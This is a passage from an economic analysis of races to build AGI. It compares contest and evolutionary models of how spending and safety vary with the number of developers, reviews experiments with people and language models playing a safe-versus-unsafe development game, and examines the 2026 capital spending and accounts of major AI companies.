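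Realistic developers may then stay out of the race. Suppose five overconfident developers with λ = 2 compete for a prize of 100 and entry is free. They invest 22.2 each, or 111 in total, so a realistic newcomer would get back less than 1 for its first unit of investment and does better to stay out. The race is then left to the developers that judge their own chances worst, even without bankruptcy or imitation. At much higher levels of overconfidence the effect reverses, because developers that feel sure of winning invest less, and realistic ones can then profit by entering.

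Overconfidence would be hard to tell from selection on relative payoff using company accounts alone, because both bring in more developers than a realistic calculation of profit would, and both can make them spend more than the prize is worth. But overconfident developers expect to make money, while a developer that has to keep ahead of its rivals may know that it is losing money and see no way to stop.

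### Splitting the same resources among more firms

Loury objected to free entry because too many firms duplicate each other's work. In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, dividing the same total resources among more firms also leads each firm to put a larger share of its resources into speed and a smaller share into safety. AGI then arrives sooner and is more likely to end in catastrophe for everyone.

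They also find a *critical market size*, below which a firm expects to gain from building AGI. Above it, firms still race, although the winner expects to be worse off than if nobody had built AGI. Wioletta Dziuda, one of the three economists, explained to UChicago Harris (2026), her university's school of public policy, that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it was in the market, so firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins."

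A small example, not from their paper, shows how such a threshold can arise. The winner of a race gets 100 if its AGI is safe. If the AGI causes a catastrophe, every firm loses 300, including those that lost the race. A firm's chance of winning equals its share of total spending on speed. If it wins, the probability that its AGI causes a catastrophe is the square root of the fraction of its own resources that it spent on speed. A firm that spends 4 percent of its resources on speed thus has a 20 percent chance of causing a catastrophe if it wins.

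Let d be that probability. If one of n equal firms increases its speed by 1 percent, its chance of winning rises by (n − 1)/n percent. Winning is worth 100(1 − d) more to it than letting an equally careless rival win. Its own d also rises by half a percent, and a catastrophe that it causes costs it 400, the lost prize plus the damage. The two effects balance when

((n − 1)/n) · 100 · (1 − d) = ½ · 400 · d

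which gives d = (n − 1)/(3n − 1).

| Firms | Probability of catastrophe | Expected payoff of the firm that wins | Expected payoff of a firm that loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20% | 20 | −60 |
| 3 | 25% | 0 | −75 |
| 4 | 27% | −9 | −82 |
| 10 | 31% | −24 | −93 |

The critical size here is three firms. With four, even the winner expects to lose 9, but a firm loses 82 if a rival wins. If the other three are racing, a firm expects to lose 64 by joining them and 82 by staying out, so it does better to race. *Strategic Preemption* also found that two states can race at a loss, but in that model it depends on the size of the prize rather than the number of competitors.

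If selection acted on relative payoff, the number of firms would no longer affect how much each invests. The damage of 300 hits everyone, so it doesn't change how firms' payoffs compare, and only the prize matters. In the example, the stable choice is then d = 67 percent for any number of firms. Likewise, total investment in Tullock's contest depended on the number of developers under Nash but not under selection. Keeping the number of AI developers small would therefore make this race safer only if the remaining ones cared more about their own payoff than their rank.

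### Mergers, subsidies and a cautious public project

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that, for profit-maximising firms, consolidation, limits on resources, commitments to go slowly, and a cautious public competitor can each help, but only in some markets.

Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on the risk of catastrophe depends on the number of firms. Below the critical market size, firms also use the resources to become safer, so a catastrophe becomes less likely, while above it a catastrophe becomes more likely. Limits on computing power could therefore raise the risk in a market with few firms and lower it in one with many. Dziuda suggested to UChicago Harris that governments might limit the number of competitors and then support those that remain, so that they have enough resources for both speed and safety. Jensen and colleagues had found that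 cheaper compute could increase or reduce safety depending on the technology, and here the effect also depends on the number of firms.

A firm can also gain by committing to go slowly if its rivals believe it. In the two-firm example, suppose one firm commits to a d of 10 percent, half its equilibrium level. The other firm then does best by reducing its own d from 20 to 13.5 percent, since it no longer needs as much speed to win. The overall probability of catastrophe falls from 20 to about 12 percent. The cautious firm's expected payoff rises from −20 to −5, and its rival's rises from −20 to 19. If the rival did not believe the commitment and kept its d at 20 percent, the cautious firm's expected payoff would fall to −36.

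AI companies have a selfish reason to call for regulation. If the law makes everyone go slowly, no company has to trust another's promise to do so. Bueno de Mesquita told UChicago Harris that companies need not be public-minded to make such calls, because common rules reduce the pressure on each firm to cut safety.

A government could enter the race with a project that puts safety first. According to UChicago Harris, the model predicts that this offers a safer way to reach AGI and can make private firms more cautious. In the two-firm example, the benefit depends largely on whether the project replaces a private firm or joins the existing ones. Suppose it has as many resources as each private firm and keeps its d at 10 percent. If it replaces the third firm in a three-firm race, the other two reduce their d from 25 to about 20 percent. If it joins a race between two firms, they hardly change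 what they do, and the overall probability of catastrophe falls only from 20 to 19 percent. A public project would do more good if it also kept a private competitor from entering, for instance by hiring the researchers who would have founded it.

### When the most reckless developer sets the danger

Polborn, one of the three economists, had earlier reached the opposite result about the number of developers in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (2025). The paper starts from physicists in the 1940s who feared that an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere. If any bomb above a certain strength would have done so, it would not have mattered who built it. In his model, the technology likewise destroys all players if it passes a single limit, which nobody knows. Each of n players chooses how many restrictions to place on its own version. The probability of catastrophe depends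 only on the player with the fewest restrictions. Each player's chance of winning follows Tullock's rule, and restrictions reduce that chance.

A player that is more careful than the most reckless one lowers its own chance of winning without making anyone safer. So in any equilibrium where players don't randomize, they all choose the same level of care, and the player that values winning most determines how high that level can be. It is also always an equilibrium for everyone to be completely reckless. Polborn concentrates on the safest equilibrium because all players prefer it and might therefore be able to coordinate on it.

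If the prize is worth π times the loss from a catastrophe, and risk rises evenly as players remove restrictions, the probability of catastrophe in this safest equilibrium is

r(n − 1)π / (n(n + π) + r(n − 1)π)

The second column of the table gives the results for r = 1 and π = 0.5, meaning the prize is worth half as much as avoiding catastrophe. The third column changes one assumption by giving each player its own unknown limit, independent of the others. Any player that passes its limit destroys everyone.

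| Players | One limit for all | A separate limit for each |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9.1% | 17.4% |
| 3 | 8.7% | 23.9% |
| 5 | 6.8% | 29.6% |
| 10 | 4.1% | 34.3% |

Each player chooses the same level in both columns. With more rivals, a small increase in strength is less likely to win the race, but the player's own death would be just as bad, so each player takes less risk. If all players share one limit, the group is therefore safer with more players, and two players are the most dangerous case. If each player has its own limit, ten players are together more dangerous than two, even though each of the ten takes less risk.

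The result also depends on the value of the prize, π. Polborn proves that two players are the worst case if π is at most 1. He considers this a mild assumption, because a player with π above 1 would accept an even gamble between winning the prize and ending the world. But a company might think of a catastrophe mainly as the loss of its own business, and it could easily value the prize more than its business. With π = 10 and r = 1, the probability of catastrophe rises from 29 percent with two players to 35 percent with four, then falls to 31 percent with ten.

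His formula understates the danger when the contest is highly decisive, because it ensures only that no player gains from a small deviation. In one of his examples, with r = 3 and π = 0.1, it gives 2.6 percent for ten players. But a single player that went up to 6 percent would gain, because it would win more than half of the races that didn't end in catastrophe. The safest level at which nobody gains from such a jump is about 3.4 percent. Two players in the same example choose 6.7 percent, so two players are still worse than ten, but by less than the formula suggests.

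### What changes when one more developer joins

The models disagree about the effect of adding developers mainly because they make different assumptions about how much of the danger each developer controls. Under Tullock's rule with n equal developers, the gain from a small increase in speed is proportional to (n − 1)/n², which is 0.25 with two developers, 0.22 with three and 0.09 with ten. If only the winner can cause a disaster, a developer's own carelessness matters only if it wins, which has probability 1/n. The gain relative to that probability is (n − 1)/n, which rises from 0.5 to 0.67 and 0.9, so each developer becomes more reckless as others join. The firms in the worked example behave this way, as do the teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model when no team knows its own or any other team's capability. Gan finds an effect in the same direction in his baseline model because he holds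 the industry's total hazard fixed.

If any developer can cause a disaster by itself, adding developers reduces what each gains from speed but not the effect of its carelessness. This is why Polborn's players become more careful, and why labs may slow down a little in Gan's alternative case, where each new lab brings its own hazard. Whether this makes everyone safer depends on whether the dangers add up. An accident caused by one lab's poor security is a separate risk, so each new lab adds another chance of one. A training method that becomes uncontrollable above a certain level of capability would be closer to Polborn's single limit, if all the labs use it.

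The effect of entry also depends on whether newcomers bring new resources. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues hold the industry's total resources fixed when they compare markets with more and fewer firms. This assumption fits the case where researchers leave one AI company to found another and take some of its investors with them. A government or a rich company from another industry would add new money. In the worked example, two firms with 50 units of resources each spend a total of 4 units on speed. Four firms that share the same 100 units spend 7.4 in total, and four firms with 50 units each spend 14.9. The probability of catastrophe is 27 percent in both four-firm races, but AGI arrives sooner when the newcomers bring their own money, which leaves less time for anyone to prevent a catastrophe.

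All these models also assume that the prize, V, stays the same however many developers compete for it. If a third developer made the winner sell its products more cheaply, V would fall. In Tullock's contest with r = 1, two profit-maximisers invest a total of 50 for a prize of 100, and three invest two thirds of the new prize. A third developer would therefore reduce total investment if it cut the prize below 75. Under selection, any fall in the prize would reduce the total.

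## What experiments with people and language models show

Nobody knows the exact prize in the AI race or how much a lead in investment improves a developer's odds of winning it. In an experiment, economists can set both and compare what people invest with the Nash and evolutionarily stable (ESS) amounts. People usually invest more than the Nash amount, but this alone does not show that they are trying to outperform their rivals.

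### How much people invest

*Overbidding and Heterogeneous Behavior in Contest Experiments* (Sheremeta, 2013) reviews 30 experiments with Tullock's contest in which r = 1 and all contestants had the same chances. In 28 of them, people invested significantly more than the Nash amount. The median excess was 72 percent, and in several experiments contestants lost money on average. Duffy and colleagues report that total investment in these experiments exceeded the prize by 15.5 percent on average. This figure is lower than 72 percent because it is measured against the prize, which is larger than the Nash total. With two contestants, for example, the Nash total is half the prize, so investing 72 percent more brings the total to only 86 percent of the prize.

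When r = 1, the ESS total equals the prize, so an average of 115.5 percent is much closer to the ESS than to Nash equilibrium. But the resemblance disappears when the number of contestants changes. Lim and colleagues, whose 2012 experiment is in Sheremeta's survey, found that people invested 30 percent more than the Nash amount with two contestants, 61 percent more with four and 230 percent more with nine. For a prize of 100, these percentages give:

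| Contestants | Nash investment of each | ESS investment of each | Observed investment of each | Observed total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 | 50 | 32.5 | 65 |
| 4 | 18.75 | 25 | 30.2 | 121 |
| 9 | 9.9 | 11.1 | 32.6 | 293 |

The ESS column assumes that contestants compare themselves only with the others in their own race. People invested just under a third of the prize whether there were two contestants or nine. This was much less than the ESS amount with two contestants, and almost three times the ESS amount with nine. Neither the Nash equilibrium nor the ESS describes this behaviour, and an average across experiments of different sizes can be close to the ESS by accident.

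People also overspend in all-pay auctions. But in rank-order tournaments, where the best performance wins and luck affects performance, Sheremeta finds that average effort is close to the Nash prediction.

### Mistakes, joy of winning and rivalry

In 2014, Sheremeta listed four possible reasons for overspending: people enjoy winning, care about doing better than others, make mistakes, or have biased judgement.

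Mistakes can raise average investment because people cannot invest less than zero but can invest far too much. In one of Sheremeta's experiments, four people competed for a prize of 120, so the Nash amount was 22.5 and the ESS amount was 30. People with a budget of 60 invested 29.3 on average, close to the ESS amount, but people with a budget of 40 invested only 21.0, although they could also have invested 30. Someone who picked an amount at random would average 30 with the larger budget and 20 with the smaller one. Duffy and colleagues point out that many investments in this experiment were at the ESS amount, but 30 is also half the larger budget and a quarter of the prize.

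Sheremeta warns that a bigger budget also makes people richer, which could make them spend more. The effect may not continue at very large budgets. Chowdhury and Marini (2024) report in *Overbidding and heterogeneous behavior in contest experiments* that analyses of the same 30 experiments show overspending first rises and then falls as the budget grows relative to the prize.

With two contestants, wrong guesses about the rival can't explain overspending, because the most profitable reply never exceeds the Nash amount, whatever the rival invests. People also overspend when they see their opponent's investment before choosing their own.

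To measure the joy of winning, Sheremeta asked people at the end of an experiment to compete for a prize worth nothing. More than 40 percent still paid for a chance to win, and those who paid more tended to have invested more when the prize was real. A contestant that values winning itself at w invests as though the prize were V + w. For the joy of winning alone to explain the median excess of 72 percent, it would have to be worth 72 percent of the prize. It could be worth that much when the prize is a few dollars, but this seems less likely when the prize is billions, although the founder of an AI company may also care much more about winning.

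Rivalry can explain only part of the overspending. If a contestant cares α times as much about lowering its rivals' average profit as about raising its own, it invests 1 + α/(n − 1) times the Nash amount, where n is the number of contestants. To match the results of Lim and colleagues, α would have to be 0.3 with two contestants, 1.8 with four and an implausible 18 with nine.

Sheremeta (2018), in *Impulsive Behavior in Competition*, tested these explanations against each other in an eight-part experiment. He found support for all of them, but impulsiveness explained overspending best. Duffy and colleagues found no relation between people's investment and their scores on a common test of impulsiveness, in which each question has a tempting wrong answer. If impulsiveness is the main cause, AI companies may overspend less than people in experiments do, because companies plan their investment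 over months instead of choosing a number within a minute.

### Removing the lowest earner

In most contest experiments, people keep playing however badly they do, but Duffy and colleagues made survival depend on results. They recruited 336 students at two Californian universities for 24 online sessions. At any time, four students in a session shared a prize of 100 in proportion to their investments (r = 1). Each had a new budget of 100 in every round and kept whatever they didn't invest. The Nash investment was 18.75 and the ESS was 25.

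After each round, there was a 10 percent chance that a newcomer would replace one of the students. In 12 sessions, the student with the lowest payoff in that round left, and in the other 12 the computer chose someone at random. Sessions lasted 96 rounds on average, and each had ten replacements, which divided it into 11 cycles.

Students earned one dollar for every 20 points they made in the last round of each cycle, so surviving one more cycle was worth about $5. If all four invested 25, a student who cut their investment to 11.6 would gain only 1.8 points of profit, or 9 cents. A student who understood the incentives under selection would therefore care much more about staying in the experiment than about maximising profit in any round.

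| | Lowest earner leaves | Random student leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Mean investment, all cycles | 25.4 | 27.5 |
| Mean investment, cycles 4–11 | 25.0 | 27.7 |
| Standard deviation, cycles 4–11 | 10.9 | 19.0 |
| Investments within 5 points of the ESS | About 35% | Under 20% |
| Average payoff per round, including unspent budget | 99.9 | 96.6 |

The difference in mean investment over all cycles is not statistically significant, but it is significant at the 5 percent level in cycles 4 to 11. Duffy and colleagues analyze these cycles separately because they expected most of the original students to have left by then. When they control for gender, grades, attitude to risk and other characteristics, the difference over all cycles is 1.9 (95 percent confidence interval 0.1 to 3.7).

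The true uncertainty may be larger, because the calculation accounts for similarity between one student's choices within a cycle but not for how the four students in a session influenced each other, and there were only 12 sessions of each kind. The difference in spread is much clearer, as students in the sessions with selection invested more consistently whether or not the first three cycles are included.

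### Why selection lowered spending

In theory, selection should raise investment from the Nash amount of 18.75 to 25. Students under selection did invest almost exactly 25 on average, but students whose survival depended on luck invested 27.7, so selection lowered investment instead of raising it.

Removing the lowest earner penalises investment above the ESS as well as below it. Suppose three students invest 25 and the fourth invests 40. The fourth loses 5.2 and the others lose 3.3 each, so the fourth has to leave. If the fourth invests 10 instead, the fourth gains 1.8 and the others gain 4.4 each, so the fourth still has to leave. Students who overspent for any reason, such as enjoying winning or making a mistake, therefore risked removal.

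Duffy and colleagues find that selection worked more by removing students who behaved differently than by changing students' behaviour. Under selection, students who survived at least two replacements were on average 9.0 points away from the ESS during their first cycle, compared with 18.5 for the others, although they were no better at predicting their rivals' investments. When Duffy and colleagues used newcomers' early choices to estimate how long they would have lasted under selection, the estimates were almost the same for both kinds of session. So newcomers behaved similarly in both, and selection kept those whose investments happened to be near 25.

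Survivors also learned to some extent. They moved closer to 25 and then mostly stayed there whatever their rivals did, as someone would play when using the strategy that is unbeatable on average. Nine of the 48 students who started in sessions with selection lasted until the end, compared with four of 48 in the other sessions and about three expected by chance alone.

The experiment made the ESS fairly easy to find. An on-screen calculator showed students their own and their rivals' expected earnings for any investment they tried, and the ESS investment, 25, was an equal share of the prize. Both kinds of session had these features, so they can't by themselves explain the difference. Selection might work more slowly without them, though.

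The result also depends on who has to leave. If a single winner took the whole prize, the lowest earner would be the loser who had invested the most. A student who invested less than the other three could never earn the least, so selection would push investment down, possibly below the Nash amount. If only the winner survived, everyone would do best to invest their whole budget. Duffy and colleagues tested neither case. A funding market that supports only the leading AI company would be closer to the second case, so the experiment is weak evidence that selection would restrain spending there.

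The students who joined as newcomers had also not seen earlier rounds, so they could not begin by copying the survivors. Behaviour might converge faster in an industry where new companies imitate successful ones.

### Choosing between safe and unsafe development

Fernández Domingos and Han tested the two-player race described earlier, in which unsafe development is faster and earns more in each round, but the winner may lose everything in a setback. They recruited 471 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and 340 finished. In the sample they analysed, the average age was 28.5 and 44 percent of participants were South African. Each person represented a company and played against one other person. A winner that always chose unsafe development had a 10, 60 or 90 percent chance of a setback.

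If players can only choose to be always safe or always unsafe, the Nash equilibrium is for everyone to be unsafe when the risk is below 51.5 percent and for everyone to be safe when it is above 92.1 percent. Between those values, either outcome is an equilibrium. The imitation model also includes the two strategies that copy the rival's last move. Its predictions below assume strong selection, and the observed shares cover the second round onwards.

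| Maximum risk | Nash equilibrium with two constant strategies | Unsafe choices predicted by imitation | Unsafe choices observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | All unsafe | 99% | 64% |
| 60% | All safe or all unsafe | 98% | 56% |
| 90% | All safe or all unsafe | 2% | 56% |

At a risk of 10 percent, people chose safe development more than a third of the time, although always being unsafe earns more points than always being safe, whether the other player is always safe or always unsafe. They weren't giving up points for the common good, since two players who are always unsafe expect 61 points each and two who are always safe expect 59.

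People behaved almost identically at risks of 60 and 90 percent. Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted before collecting the data that people would act more safely at the higher risk. Two players who are always unsafe expect 27 points each at 60 percent but only 7 at 90 percent. The result is consistent with the two-strategy Nash analysis, which doesn't determine which equilibrium people will choose at either risk. Under strong selection, the imitation model predicts a change from almost always unsafe to almost always safe, which didn't happen.

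An average of 56 percent could also come from a mix of pairs that were always safe and pairs that were always unsafe. Players in the same pair tended to make similar choices, especially at high risk, but many people chose safe in some rounds and unsafe in others. No group faced a risk above 92.1 percent, so the experiment did not test whether people choose safe when all-safe is the only equilibrium of the two-strategy game.

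The higher share of unsafe choices at 10 percent risk is significant in a simple comparison, but not after controlling for participants' characteristics. Fernández Domingos and Han added the 10 percent group later, and 69 percent of its members were South African, compared with 23 percent of the group facing a 60 percent risk and 43 percent of the group facing a 90 percent risk. Differences between the participants might therefore explain some of the gap.

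With weak selection and frequent random experimentation, the imitation model comes much closer to the observed behaviour. But that much noise makes it predict a mixture of safe and unsafe choices at every level of risk, so the closer match only weakly supports the model.

### Following a rival and falling behind

People were more likely to choose unsafe development if their rival had just done so. In the main analysis, a rival's unsafe choice multiplied the odds of an unsafe choice by about 2.4, which would raise the probability from 50 percent to about 70 percent. In another analysis, which allows each pair its own general tendency to choose unsafe development, the effect was less than half as large and narrowly missed statistical significance. That analysis may understate the effect, because two people who provoke each other from the start will both look as if they simply prefer unsafe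 development.

The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title, *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development*, suggests. After a round in which both players were safe, a player's odds of choosing unsafe development next were about a third higher for each step of progress it was behind its rival. This result is barely statistically significant, and it loses significance if the analysis leaves out players' first-round choices. After a player had chosen unsafe development, the relation reversed, and players who were ahead were slightly more likely to choose it again. Averaged over all situations, there was no clear relation between a player's position and its next choice.

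Part of the difficulty is that unsafe choices put players ahead, so someone who often chooses unsafe development will often be in front, even if being in front makes people more careful. Fernández Domingos and Han looked for effects of position and the rival's last move only after their original hypotheses had failed, and they warn against treating either as a cause.

They also asked people to choose between gambles before the race, and those who picked riskier gambles were no more likely to be unsafe. But in the experiment of Duffy and colleagues, students who rated themselves more willing to take risks invested more. Each extra point on the seven-point rating scale went with about 1.8 more points of investment. Attitudes to risk might matter more for spending than for safety, but the two experiments also measured these attitudes differently.

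### Language models in the same race

*Humans Are More Diverse* reports how seven language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic played this race. Each model played 30 races against a copy of itself. The table compares how often the models and people made unsafe choices.

| Player | First five rounds | 10% risk | 60% risk | 90% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% | 12% | 15% | 15% |
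| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% | Not given | Not given | Not given |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% | Almost 100% | Not given | Almost 0% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% | 58% | 50% | 57% |
| People | 56% | 64% | 56% | 56% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 73% | 100% | 72% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 73–83% | 84% | 71% | 63% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 83% | 100% | 80% | 70% |

The Gemini models chose unsafe development less often as the risk rose, while the two GPT models hardly reacted to it. Claude Opus 5 reacted most. It chose unsafe development 33 percent of the time on average, which suggests that it also mostly chose safe development at a risk of 60 percent. If so, it usually chose the constant strategy that gives two identical players the highest payoff, which is unsafe at a risk of 10 percent and safe at 60 and 90 percent. Two copies of a model can do this more easily than two strangers, because copies tend to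 make the same choice in the same situation.

On average, GPT-5.4-nano was unsafe almost as often as people, but it played differently. When the researchers trained a statistical model to predict each player's next choice, the rival's last move accounted for 48 percent of the predictive weight for people and 7 percent for GPT-5.4-nano. The figure for Claude Sonnet 5 was 51 percent, although Sonnet was unsafe much less often than people. A language model that matches people's average may therefore be a poor guide to how they would respond to a rival.

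Individual people also differed more from one another than repeated runs of one model did. The researchers sorted play in the first five rounds into 11 common patterns, and people showed all of them. All of Claude Opus 5's runs fell into two patterns, and 95 percent of GPT-5-nano's fell into three. This is not very surprising, since the human data come from 340 people and each model's data come from repeated runs of the same system.

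Instructions affected the models much more than attitudes to risk affected people. The researchers told models that their company's executive was anywhere from very cautious to very willing to take risks. Moving from the most cautious description to the least raised the share of unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. Someone using language models to predict what AI developers will do could therefore get almost any answer by changing how they describe the developers.

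It is also unclear how well the models understood the race. The researchers tested understanding in a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which wasn't one of the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time, but worked out the next state of the race correctly only 22 percent of the time and the expected payoff 17 percent of the time. Its choices also depended on the story around the game, although the rules were the same. It never chose unsafe development with one story, but chose it up to a third of the time with others. The seven models may understand the race much better.

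### Races with three to five models

The researchers also ran races with three, four and five copies of GPT-5-nano and GPT-5.4-nano, with ten races for each combination of model, number of players and risk level.

| Players | GPT-5-nano, unsafe choices | GPT-5.4-nano, unsafe choices |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 16% | 84% |
| 4 | 27% | 87% |
| 5 | 22% | 84% |

In the imitation model of Han and colleagues, the risk must be higher for safety to spread in races with more players. The language models did not become steadily more unsafe as the number of players grew. But this is not a clean test of the model, because adding players also changed the payoffs in each round and made the instructions longer, and the races did not involve imitation between generations of players.

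When the researchers did not describe its executive, GPT-5-nano chose unsafe development 20 percent of the time when it was leading and 33 percent when it was last. When they described the executive as willing to take risks, the order reversed, to 63 percent when leading and 50 percent when last. They suspect that the most unsafe players had moved into the lead, a problem that also affects the evidence about people who fall behind. Without such a description, GPT-5.4-nano chose unsafe development 84 to 87 percent of the time in every position.

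### Small stakes, student subjects and private risk

The prize in the race between people was worth £2, and the students in the contest with selection could not lose any of their own money. With more at stake, people might think harder and make fewer mistakes. They might also care more about survival, which would bring them closer to the evolutionarily stable strategy (ESS). The experiments can't show which effect would be stronger for a company with billions to lose.

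Students and online participants also decide alone, while the head of an AI company answers to a board and investors. The students knew the exact rule for who had to leave, but a company may not know whether its investors will judge it by profit, technical progress or rank among competitors. Each standard would encourage different spending.

Duffy and colleagues used only r = 1, where selection should make total investment equal to the prize, so they did not test the more striking prediction that developers would together spend more than the prize when r is higher. They also kept four students in each race and compared each student only with the other three. An experiment could instead match ten people in pairs and remove the lowest earner among all ten. For a prize of 100, the ESS would then be 27.8 per person, compared with 50 if each person were compared only with their partner. The Nash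 amount would be 25 in both cases. If people invested about the same in both versions, something other than the pressure to survive would be determining their spending.

In all the races between people and between language models, a setback hurt only the player who had it. When the risk is shared, predictions for labs that maximise profit and labs that must outperform their rivals differ much more. In Gan's model, profit-maximising labs slow down as a catastrophe becomes more likely, but labs that must outperform their rivals develop at the maximum speed however large the danger is. Economists could test this by letting four people choose how fast to develop, cancelling everyone's earnings after a disaster, and replacing the lowest earner whenever no disaster occurs. If the players care most about avoiding replacement, raising the probability of a disaster should hardly slow them down.

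## What AI developers' spending and conduct can show

Outsiders know less about AI companies than economists know about the people in their experiments. Outsiders can track the companies' total spending and revenue fairly well, but they have to guess what winning the race is worth and how much of the spending is meant to win it.

### What the companies spend and earn

Amazon, Alphabet (the owner of Google), Meta and Microsoft are building AI data centres on a very large scale. In *Follow the CAPEX*, Fitzgerald (2026) calculates that their planned capital spending for 2026 totals $720 to $740 billion. Capital spending goes on lasting assets such as buildings and chips. He puts their third-quarter total at over $210 billion, 84 percent more than a year earlier. The table combines his figures for planned spending with quarterly figures from Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации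 из-за ИИ*, which relays the *Financial Times*, and share prices mostly from The Business Times' *Big Tech’s US$750 billion AI bet collides with slowing growth* (2026). Free cash flow is the cash a company's business brings in, minus its capital spending.

| Company | Capital spending planned for 2026 | Capital spending, third quarter | Free cash flow, third quarter | Share price after the results |
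|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $220 billion | $75.8 billion | −$33.5 billion | −7% |
| Alphabet | $195–205 billion | Over $50 billion | −$9.1 billion | −13% |
| Meta | $135–145 billion | $35 billion | −$2.1 billion | −10% |
| Microsoft | $170 billion | $45.2 billion | $18.6 billion | −0.2% |

The plans are the companies' own statements, and quarterly results are normally unaudited. Negative free cash flow doesn't mean that a company made a loss, because when calculating profit, the company spreads the cost of a chip over the years it uses the chip. According to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026), seven large technology companies, including these four, made a combined net profit of $141.6 billion in the same quarter, 21 percent more than a year earlier.

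Anthropic had to publish its accounts before it sold shares to the public in November 2026. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026) reports third-quarter revenue of $16.96 billion, which is unaudited, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026). By the end of October, the company put its revenue at about $81 billion a year, based on recent business. Its net loss for the first nine months was about $104 billion. Most of this came from revaluing convertible notes and similar liabilities, which grew as Anthropic became more valuable, so the loss is a very poor measure of what Anthropic spent on the race. OpenAI has not sold shares to the public and doesn't have to publish such accounts, so outsiders depend on its announcements and on leaks.

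Anthropic has also committed to paying about $900.9 billion, nearly all of it for computing, as NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Share Price* (2026) reports from the company's filing. EconoTimes reports an estimated $150 to $175 billion in further payments outside that total. These sums cover many years, and adding them to the capital spending in the table would count many of the same chips twice. For example, Anthropic will pay Amazon at least $110 billion by 2036 for computing, and Amazon has to build data centres to provide it.

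None of these totals separates safety from capability. Gan assumed that labs put 5 percent of their compute into safety research, but nobody can check that figure against company accounts, because the same chips can train a model, test it for dangerous behaviour or serve customers. The share of staff working on safety would be a poor substitute, because a team with a tenth of the staff could have far more or far less than a tenth of the resources, depending on how much computing it gets. Anthropic's computing expenses for the first nine months of 2026 rose by $14.4 billion, or 329 percent, which implies a total of about $18.8 billion. It had about 5,300 employees, so it spent roughly $3.5 million on computing per employee.

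### How large the prize would have to be

Suppose the four companies in the table are equal rivals, and their planned spending for 2026, about $730 billion, is everything they invest in the race. With r = 1, four profit-maximisers invest 75 percent of the prize in total, and four developers under selection invest all of it. Spending of $730 billion is therefore consistent with profit-maximisers racing for a prize of $973 billion or developers under selection racing for a prize of $730 billion. An observer would need an estimate of the prize, V, accurate to within about a third to tell which is the case.

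The assumptions about spending matter more than the choice between Nash and ESS:

| What counts as investment | Total | Prize that fits Nash | Prize that fits the ESS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plans for 2026, r = 1 | $730 billion | $973 billion | $730 billion |
| Plans for 2026, r = 0.5 | $730 billion | $1,947 billion | $1,460 billion |
| Plans for 2026 and a forecast for 2027, r = 1 | $1,893 billion | $2,524 billion | $1,893 billion |
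| Half of the plans for 2026, minus a third for resale value, r = 1 | $243 billion | $324 billion | $243 billion |

The 2027 forecast is a Bank of America estimate, reported by LaC News24, of up to $1,163 billion for the large cloud companies, which may include more than these four. The one half and the one third in the last row are only examples, but both corrections are needed. Much of the spending serves customers who already pay. Third-quarter sales at Azure, Microsoft's cloud business, grew 48 percent from a year earlier to $33.2 billion, and Google's cloud sales more than doubled. But some of these customers are AI developers. When Anthropic rents chips from Google, its payments count as Google's revenue, even if Anthropic uses the chips to race against Google.

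Unlike the loser's investment in Tullock's contest, chips and buildings also keep some value after a company loses, because it can rent them out, even to a competitor. SpaceX's AI business, which makes the Grok models, has agreed to rent computing to Anthropic for up to $120.5 billion, or about $3.1 billion a month, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026). Anthropic has less protection because it cannot cancel most of its cloud contracts, while its own customers can leave at any time, according to Kahn's *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (2026).

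The prize may include income that a company would otherwise lose. Google has added AI answers to its search engine to keep people from moving to chatbots, although The Business Times reports that this has made search less profitable. A company in that position might spend heavily on AI even if it expected to earn less than before, because it would earn less still if it stayed out. Its incentive to spend again depends on the difference between what it would earn by winning and by losing, which company accounts don't show.

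Share prices provide a rough check. Scripps News' *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026) reports that the sale valued Anthropic at $1.5 trillion. That price depends on Anthropic's chance of winning, what it would earn without winning, and the money it still has to spend, so it isn't an estimate of V. But under selection with r = 1, equal developers only break even, so one that had not yet invested would be worth little more than its cash. By the middle of 2026, Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still held almost $132 billion. The share sale added roughly $79 billion, which means buyers valued the company at well over a trillion dollars more than its cash.

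Investors therefore expect a large profit, which fits Nash equilibrium better than the ESS. But the profit is too large to fit the simplest Nash contest at current levels of planned investment. Four equal profit-maximisers with r = 1 would each expect a profit of a sixteenth of the prize, so an expected profit of $1.3 trillion would imply a prize of about $21 trillion and total investment of about $16 trillion, far more than is planned. Perhaps r is well below 1, Anthropic is stronger than its rivals, or there will be room for several profitable companies. Investors may also be too optimistic.

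### Whether developers accept losses to keep up

In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic went from an operating profit of $974 million to an operating loss of $567 million. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, attributes the change to $5 billion of short-term computing. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger thezvi judges that Anthropic also struggled against OpenAI and other rivals that quarter. A developer that has to keep up with its rivals would take such a loss rather than fall behind. A profit-maximiser with more customers than it could serve would also rent extra chips at a temporary loss if it expected the customers to stay, and Anthropic's revenue grew 47 percent that quarter. The accounts would distinguish the two explanations only if they showed what return Anthropic expected when it signed the contracts.

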